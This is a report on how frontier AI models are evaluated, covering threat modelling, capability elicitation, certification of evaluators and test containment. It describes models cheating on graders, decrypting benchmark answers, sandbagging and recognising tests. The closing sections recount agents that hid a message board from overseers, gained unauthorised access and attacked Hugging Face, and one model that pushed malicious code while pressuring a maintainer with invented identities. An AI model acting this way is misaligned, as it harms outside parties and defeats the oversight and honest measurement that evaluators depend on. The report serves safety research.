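# Competencies needed to evaluate frontier AI models, and whether they can be certified

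## What evaluating a frontier model involves and what certification means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Evaluating one means running structured tests of what it can do, what it tends to do and what people can make it do, especially where it might contribute to severe harm. Developers test their own models, and external evaluators test them too. Some external evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Others are private organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

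Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", and so far they have used the amount of computation used in training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of 2026 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training computation is only a proxy for capability. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers these models, had 5 to 15 providers in mind, and they warned that the EU threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

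### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and an evaluator has to find out whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

The evaluator must first define the harm precisely enough that a test could rule it in or out. The Illinois Act, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One of the routes it lists is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, excluding information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. So the evaluator has to ask what the model adds to what a person could already do, which takes some understanding of how such harms happen. Someone without that understanding will ask whether the model is good at biology. It probably is,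 but that doesn't show whether it would give someone meaningful extra help with a weapon.

Evaluators next need a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor could cause the harm and where an AI model would help. (The EU code calls this "risk modelling", since "threat modelling" has its own meaning in cybersecurity.) AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says the institute could not turn test results into assessments of risk without rigorous risk modelling. This work requires people who know the weapon and the likely attacker, and often highly sensitive information about both. The threat model also affects the design of the test. If the attacker is a novice, the prompts should be ones a novice would write, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded sessions with such users. An evaluator who lacks the subject knowledge may test the wrong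 step, such as recall of facts about pathogens when the novice's main difficulty is the laboratory work.

Testing the harm itself would be dangerous, so the evaluator builds tasks that stand in for it. AISI used four kinds:

- Question sets with automatic grading, which are cheap and cover a lot of ground.
- Agent tasks, which put the model inside a scaffold (software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) and set it a job of many steps.
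- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and probe both its abilities and its safeguards.
- Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and without it, say with an internet search alone.

The institute ran these in tiers, starting with automated tests that took a few days. If the results raised concern, it did one to two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute did not settle whether the automated tests might miss problems that the last tier would catch.

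Designing the tasks requires both subject knowledge and an understanding of measurement. The most important property of a test is construct validity, meaning that it measures the capability that leads to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives the example of a bioweapons test that may only measure general microbiology. Another example is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must find a hidden marker in a target computer system. It may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at attack. Difficulty also matters, because a test that is too easy gives no warning and one that is too hard misses dangers already present. A score means little without a baseline, and the result of a human baseline depends on whether the participants had internet access, how long they had, and whether they had any reason to try.

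The evaluator then needs the right version of the model. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal is little evidence of what they can do. AISI therefore wanted a "helpful only" version alongside the one for release, and the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model. Under the EU code, evaluation teams should also get the model's raw reasoning where appropriate, and enough time, with 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Using this access takes engineering skill. An inexperienced evaluator might test the public version, count its refusals as failures and so underestimate the model's ability.

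A model rarely performs at its best on the first attempt, even when it is not deliberately underperforming. Capability elicitation uses better prompts, extra training and scaffolds to bring out its best performance, and the threat model determines how much elicitation is enough. Signatories of the EU code commit to at least matching what the relevant misuse actors could manage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators also register this match in advance. Too little effort leads to under-elicitation, a result below the model's real ability. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same tasks used for scoring will instead get a score that is too high, which is why AISI kept the two sets of tasks separate. Developers do not always show that their own elicitation is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*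 (2025) gives one company's framework half marks on this point, partly because the phrase "we seek to equip the model" states an intention rather than a commitment.

Scoring is nearly mechanical for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, AISI had subject experts write a marking guide, had a language model apply it, and calibrated that model against marks from human experts. Someone also has to check how the model being tested passed its tasks. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated cheating. An evaluator who trusted the automatic score could have published a quite different figure without noticing that they had to choose how to handle cheating.

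Evaluators should plan the statistical analysis before they run the tests. AISI wrote up its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of the report before it began work on the model, and called this preregistration. Models behave differently from run to run, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that small changes in a prompt or setting can shift the result. A person with statistical training will therefore want to know how much a score would vary if the test were repeated, especially when it is close to a threshold, while a beginner may run the test once and report the score too precisely.

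The remaining step is to judge whether the model has reached a risk threshold, a level of capability that the developer has defined in advance and at which it promises stronger precautions. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, which is roughly the question in the example. A "CB-2" model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold and judged that it fell short of the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

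A score alone can't yield that kind of verdict. Someone has to reason from the evidence to the conclusion, and the Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes that reviewers commonly find in this reasoning: treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, selecting favorable data, arguing in circles, and overestimating attackers' limits when a simple trick would get past the safeguards.

Most of the errors in this sequence, such as weak prompts, refusals counted as failures and tasks that are too hard, make a model look less dangerous than it is. The final report may then look just like a skilled evaluator's report on a harmless model.

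### Certifying a model, a management system or an evaluator

Certification is a third party's attestation that something meets stated requirements. In the debate about frontier AI, the thing being certified may be a model, a developer's management system or an evaluator, and these are easy to confuse.

Certifying a model would mean giving confident assurance that it is safe, which the UK institute declined to do from the start. In February 2024, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described a science with "virtually no established standards of best practice" and said the goal was not to designate any system as "safe". That October, the institute still considered the science "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification. Models and tests have changed a great deal since, but the underlying difficulty has persisted. In September 2026, *Proposals for Third-Party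 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), called it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles and procedures for reaching its objectives in some area. Certification of these systems is long established. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, lists ISO 9001, the best known standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, among its examples. AI now has its own standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit against it. Such a certificate attests that a developer has certain procedures and follows them, not that a given model is safe, and a company can follow its testing procedure exactly and still test badly. The yearly audit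 that Illinois will require of large developers from 2028 is closer to management system certification than to a test of the model, since the auditor reports on compliance with the Act and on the developer's internal controls.

Certifying an evaluator attests only that a person or firm can do the work described in the previous pages well. The institute's early caution was about models and does not directly apply here. A weather forecaster can be demonstrably good even though no forecast is a guarantee. But the two issues are connected, because certification needs stated requirements, and if experts have not settled what a good evaluation is, they will struggle to specify what a good evaluator must be able to do.

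### Who checks whom

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, define the terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). A third party is a person or organisation that is independent of whoever provides the thing being assessed and has no user's interest in it. A developer's statement about its own product is only a "declaration", and an outside consultant whom the developer controls still counts as the developer. Developers can have some control over outside evaluations of AI models too. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. The standard gives no figure for how much control of this kind an assessor can accept and still be a third party.

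In ISO/IEC terminology, certification can apply to a product, process, management system or person, while accreditation is reserved for the bodies that do the assessing. Accreditation is third-party attestation that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. An individual evaluator could therefore hold a certificate, while a testing organisation would seek accreditation, though "certifying evaluators" is used loosely for both. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification and accreditation to other organisations. One of these is ANAB in the United States, which has accredited more than 2,500 organisations in about 80 countries, according to ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*.

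| Who checks | Whom or what | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | A certification body or a testing organisation | Accreditation |
| Certification body | A person, a product or a management system | Certification |
| Testing organisation | A model | A test result |

Governments can step into this chain through designation, which an ISO/IEC definition of 2004, reproduced by Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, describes as "governmental authorization of a conformity assessment body to perform specified assessment activities". California chose this route in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law directs a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers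 do not have to hire an IVO, and publishing the criteria is expressly not a state endorsement of any AI model. Licensing usually goes further by barring anyone without a licence from doing the work. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to retain IVOs for their audits and would have the US government license and oversee those IVOs.

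Each link in such a chain needs people who can recognise competence in the link below. Under a different law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities designate the bodies that assess digital products. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), says in its guidance that the authorities' own staff need the knowledge, experience and training to judge every requirement those bodies must meet. Some laws on frontier models already require competence. An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", and developers who sign the EU code must engage "adequately qualified" external evaluators, unless a model is similar enough to one already found safe or a proper search finds none. These texts name experience and credentials as signs of competence, and California has deferred its criteria. None of them contains a test that would distinguish an evaluator who found no danger because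 there was none from one who did not know how to look, and it is still an open question who could make that distinction and how.

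## Capability elicitation

Unskilled evaluators often make mistakes in capability elicitation. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have misunderstood the prompt, a tool may have broken, or the evaluator may have ended the run too soon. Failure is therefore weaker evidence than success, so evaluators treat a score as a lower bound on ability.

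That reading holds only if the successes are genuine. UK AISI analysed runs from its cyber tests and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public test of finding obscure facts on the web and decrypted the answers.

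Elicitation is experimental work in which the evaluator runs the model, reads what it did, changes something and runs it again. In July 2026 the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published guidance on this for external evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends dividing the test tasks into three sets. The evaluator explores two to five items by hand, uses a tuning set (typically 70–80% of the items) to try out prompts and settings, and does not look at the final set until tuning is over. The network calls failing to keep these sets apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

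The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agent tasks, red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which are much of the work of assessing a dangerous capability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agentic capabilities as a priority for the network's next round.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

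The easiest way to raise a score is to write a better prompt. The evaluator decides how to word the task, how to format it and whether to suggest a strategy, such as breaking the problem into parts. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. An evaluator who reuses last year's prompt may therefore make a new model look worse than it is. The opposite error is to include a hint in the prompt that only an expert would know and report the result as what a novice could get.

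Next the evaluator chooses the model's tools and its scaffold. The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and acts again. Other scaffolds have the model write a plan first, or have several copies of the model propose and rate each step.

Measurements differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions from a test for general assistants, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, so some of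 the gap may be due to the tools. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off, though a determined user would turn it on.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between METR's general-purpose scaffolds and those that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own coding products. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. Across repeated resampling of the results, Anthropic's scaffold beat METR's in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's beat METR's in 14.5% for GPT-5. Both products are designed for a person to check in, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though there was no user. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that a given model's pass rate differed by no more than 8 points between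 scaffolds, though the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Two of these three comparisons used mainly software tasks and the third did not, which may explain part of the disagreement. In any case, an evaluator can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, so they need to try more than one scaffold on the tuning tasks and shouldn't assume that the most elaborate one is best.

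Elicitation could greatly improve earlier models' performance. Starace cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. UK AISI's 2025 protocol refers to research estimating that such techniques help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

### Computation per attempt

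Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task. A low cap saves money, and until recently it reduced accuracy only slightly, because models tended to get stuck early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, reports that this changed for models released from November 2025. The institute raised its cap to 50 million tokens and found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after passing 10 million.

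A low token cap distorts results by cutting off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to about 14. A decision-maker could reasonably respond quite differently to these two estimates for the same models.

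The effect is not universal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity, using one scaffold and running each task five times under each of two conditions. The average gains over the usual published budgets were:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
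|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages hide wide differences between models. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. UK AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where it gets little feedback.

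To choose a cap, the evaluator can plot the score against the budget and see whether it is still rising at the largest budget tested. Scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that the institute tested on its set of short cyber tasks. A flat curve is harder to interpret because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, a time or step limit can flatten a curve that would otherwise have kept rising.

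### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a task once may succeed on the next try. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@*k*. With *p* at 5%, this chance is about 40% over ten attempts and 92% over 50. An evaluator who makes one attempt per task and dismisses a 5% success rate may therefore overlook something that a patient attacker would very probably achieve.

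A 5% success rate is often an average over many tasks, so using it to calculate a model's chance of success over repeated attempts can be badly misleading. Suppose a model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19. After 50 attempts at each task, it will still have solved only 5% of them. The attempts are not independent draws with a 5% chance of success, because the model lacks the same knowledge every time. Evaluators therefore need to measure success over repeated attempts at individual tasks rather than apply this calculation to an overall score.

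Models also repeat themselves within a run. McFadyen and colleagues let them submit repeated answers and stopped a run when three in a row meant the same thing. Without feedback, 92–100% of runs on four of the five tests ended this way rather than by running out of tokens. Many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. When the researchers divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse than with a single long attempt.

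Someone must also pick out the successful attempt. Pass@*k* counts a success if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect judge. An attacker with 50 candidate programs for breaking into a computer can run them all and see which one works, but a novice with 50 versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is good, and each trial could take weeks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues also tried scoring only the first or last answer instead of the best. Scores fell on most tests, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model as the judge could recover much of this loss on some tests.

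The evaluator has to decide how many attempts the attacker could make and who would judge them, and state both in the report. In a comparison of documentation for 2025 models, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic reported results over 5 attempts for some virology questions, OpenAI over 12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind over 10 to 50 for cyber tests. Five other companies, including Meta and xAI, did not mention elicitation methods in their documentation.

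### Fine-tuning and versions without refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. It matters most when an attacker could also fine-tune the model, because the developer has published it or someone might steal it. METR (2024), in early guidelines for evaluators, gave another reason to fine-tune, which is that active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

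Researchers have tested elicitation on deliberately locked models, which are trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), which reviews this work, says that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often brings back the locked ability. The evaluator must find or write those demonstrations, and in a specialised field this takes an expert. Poor demonstrations can leave the ability hidden, while any that contain solutions to the test tasks inflate the score by teaching the model the answers.

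Evaluators need to address refusals separately. Using a "helpful only" version of the model largely removes them, and OpenAI used a related approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company switched off production safeguards for two tests of the model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one and 42.4% on the other.

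Evaluators have to decide how to count any refusals that remain. On some tests, OpenAI counts them as successes to obtain a "conservative upper bound", according to its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This avoids mistaking caution for inability, but a model can then raise its score by refusing more often. A few of Astra's large gains may have come from this adjustment, according to the same commentary. NAAIMES offers no robust way to prevent unintended refusals and recommends reading the logs to find them.

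### Knowing when to stop

An evaluator could always try one more prompt, but METR's 2024 guidelines offer a stopping rule based on why the model failed. Some failures have little to do with ability and have an easy general fix, such as when the model refuses, formats its answer wrongly, stops with most of its budget left, or runs into a software bug. The evaluator should fix these and rerun the task, even in the final test. Other failures look like real limits, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try to overcome these on the practice tasks, but accept them if they reappear in the final test. A third kind of failure is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on another. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

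The evaluator can stop working on the practice tasks after dealing with every major kind of failure, or after fixing the five main causes if new ones are appearing. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team tests that declaration by trying to do better. This would directly measure how much a result depends on who did the testing, which neither Starace's comparison nor METR's later one was designed to do. METR described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

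Tool faults can have large effects that are hard to see in a total score. In Starace's study, a software defect spoiled many of Opus 4.7's runs. The gap between scaffolds on the harder questions was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures and 28 when they were excluded. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. A provider may also serve a model in a degraded form, so NAAIMES advises comparing early results with published scores. Finding such faults requires reading transcripts, and METR thought that an attentive person without subject expertise could spot many of them. Subject expertise is still needed to judge, for example, whether a failure in virology reflects a real limit of the model.

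Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case, because a model holding back can give the same wrong answers as one that doesn't know. A low success rate on easy tasks is a warning sign, though it may also mean that the elicitation was poor. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes another check, in which researchers add random noise to a model. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted whatever was concealing the ability. The signal may be weaker on difficult tests, where noise more easily disrupts the ability itself. Blind tests using models with hidden capabilities could show whether a given evaluator would detect them.

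### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes it harder to decide when to stop elicitation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model from each of the three large US developers did best in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the US level within months.

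A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on their answers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a right one. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is.

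The newer *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points to a stronger effect. When a line was added to one test saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one scenario. The result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line also hints at what the test measures.

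These experiments concern conduct more than ability, and it is unclear how far their results apply to capability tests. A model that recognises a capability test might hold back, or it might look for the answers, as Opus 4.6 did. Evaluators can check the model's reasoning for mentions of testing, and they can vary the cues to see whether the score changes. But NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Better disguise can't entirely solve the problem either. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so the task itself may reveal the test. A low score from a model that recognises tests is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older model, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much weaker.

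### Matching effort to the attacker

Heavy elicitation, on the other hand, may overstate the danger. A model with no safeguards, a scaffold tuned by specialists, 50 million tokens, 50 attempts and a perfect judge may do things that hardly any real user would get it to do. If a developer delays or restricts a useful model because of such results, people lose some of its benefits for little gain in safety.

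The usual view is that elicitation effort should match that of the actor in the threat model, which is also the standard in the EU code. UK AISI's protocol notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computation they can afford. Microsoft's safety framework says that the resources applied to elicitation should be "extrapolated out" to those of the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Microsoft's framework 75% on this point but criticizes it for not specifying those resources.

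Low costs weaken the case for light testing when an evaluation is meant to match a novice attacker. At the institute's 50-million-token cap, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 50 runs at the average price would cost about $500, which would stop few attackers. Lack of skill might stop more, though a novice can use a scaffold that someone else has shared. METR added that many people will try many approaches when a model is widely available, and that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting might achieve. The strongest reason for testing lightly is that many answers are of limited use to a novice who cannot recognise the right one.

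McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, because results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do and results at low budgets indicate what others could do. Evaluators can also report results across different scaffolds and numbers of attempts. This takes more resources than a single test, but it lets readers who think the strongest setting is unrealistic look at a weaker one. If evaluators report only a lightly elicited score, nobody can work out from it what a stronger attempt would have found.

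## Machine-learning engineering and the safe running of tests

Good elicitation is no use if the test is broken. Someone has to build the tasks, run them on machines that keep the model contained, mark the results and keep a record that other people can check. Containment has become harder as models have improved. In July 2026, AI agents in cyber tests at OpenAI and UK AISI acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the tests.

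### The parts of a test

In one kind of capture-the-flag task, a model must break into a practice server and retrieve a hidden flag. An engineer first builds the task environment by setting up the server, adding the weakness that the model is supposed to exploit, and writing the instructions. The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warns that testing agents without such safeguards could put critical systems at risk. An agent loop, the core of a scaffold, passes each command to the sandbox and returns the output to the model until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, marks the answer. The transcript is a log of every step.

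Evaluators can use existing software for some of this. AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, as open-source software in May 2024, and has since published a playbook of its engineering methods. But each new task still needs its own environment and marking rule, and a fault in any part of the setup can make the score too high or too low.

| Part | A fault that makes the model look weaker | A fault that makes it look stronger |
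|---|---|---|
| Task | The intended solution doesn't work | The answer is on a public website |
| Sandbox | A missing software package stops a sound attempt | An unplanned route to the internet lets the model look things up |
| Agent loop | A tool fails, or the loop ends the run early | The loop gives hints that a real user wouldn't have |
| Grader | It rejects a right answer over its formatting | It accepts a right answer that the model got by cheating |
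| Log | Gaps hide the tool fault behind a failure | A false entry hides the cheating behind a success |

Running the test more times reduces sampling error but does not fix these faults, since a model will fail a task with no working solution every time. An engineer can catch many of them beforehand by checking that the grader passes a known correct solution and fails both an empty answer and one obtained by an obvious shortcut.

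### Broken tasks and faulty graders

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July, had faults of both kinds. It has 898 tasks, and in each the model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

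If the evaluator dropped those 198 tasks, a model that solved 500 would score 71% instead of 56%. The fairer figure probably lies between the two, because some of the 198 may be possible but very hard.

The two estimates of how many tasks are broken are hard to reconcile. Thirty percent of 898 is about 270, so if the creators are right, models have produced correct answers for roughly 70 tasks that have no intended solution. Either the creators' estimate is too high or models got some of those answers in an unintended way. The second is plausible because OpenAI's grader checked the flag but not how the agent had obtained it. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task, and that they could have earned a perfect score by submitting it.

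Other graders have had the same weakness. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It found a way to read the hidden copy, submitted that as its own work, and received full credit. OpenAI reports that cheating of this general kind increased over the training runs that produced the model that led the July attack, so the grading fault may have affected the model's later behaviour as well as its score.

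Small faults can also change a published comparison. In Starace's study, a software defect spoiled runs, and the choice of how to treat those runs doubled the gap between scaffolds. A reader who saw only the final number would not have known about that choice.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began in May 2026, about two months before the attack, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, after some of them had received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

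The store failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the message board existed or why it mattered.

By the next day, agents had built another one. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

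Broken tasks were a major cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents' reasoning, which METR could read, shows they expected a grader to review their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

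To bring out the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Both choices added to the risk, and the agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. Heavier elicitation therefore calls for stronger containment, and an evaluator who is good at elicitation but careless about containment is dangerous.

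OpenAI has since stopped using the research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning across training and evaluation. When a serious alert arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so the pause rule may be the more important change.

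Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards and planned fixes from the investigation.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. No agent broke out of the sandbox, because the institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned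 actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour.

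AISI acknowledged its own part in this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary, and no system monitored the runs as they happened. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. That error can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

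AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume, after the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. The institute had also promised to check that the intended route to each solution works. In a follow-up three weeks later, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

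The incident also raised a question about how to read transcripts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

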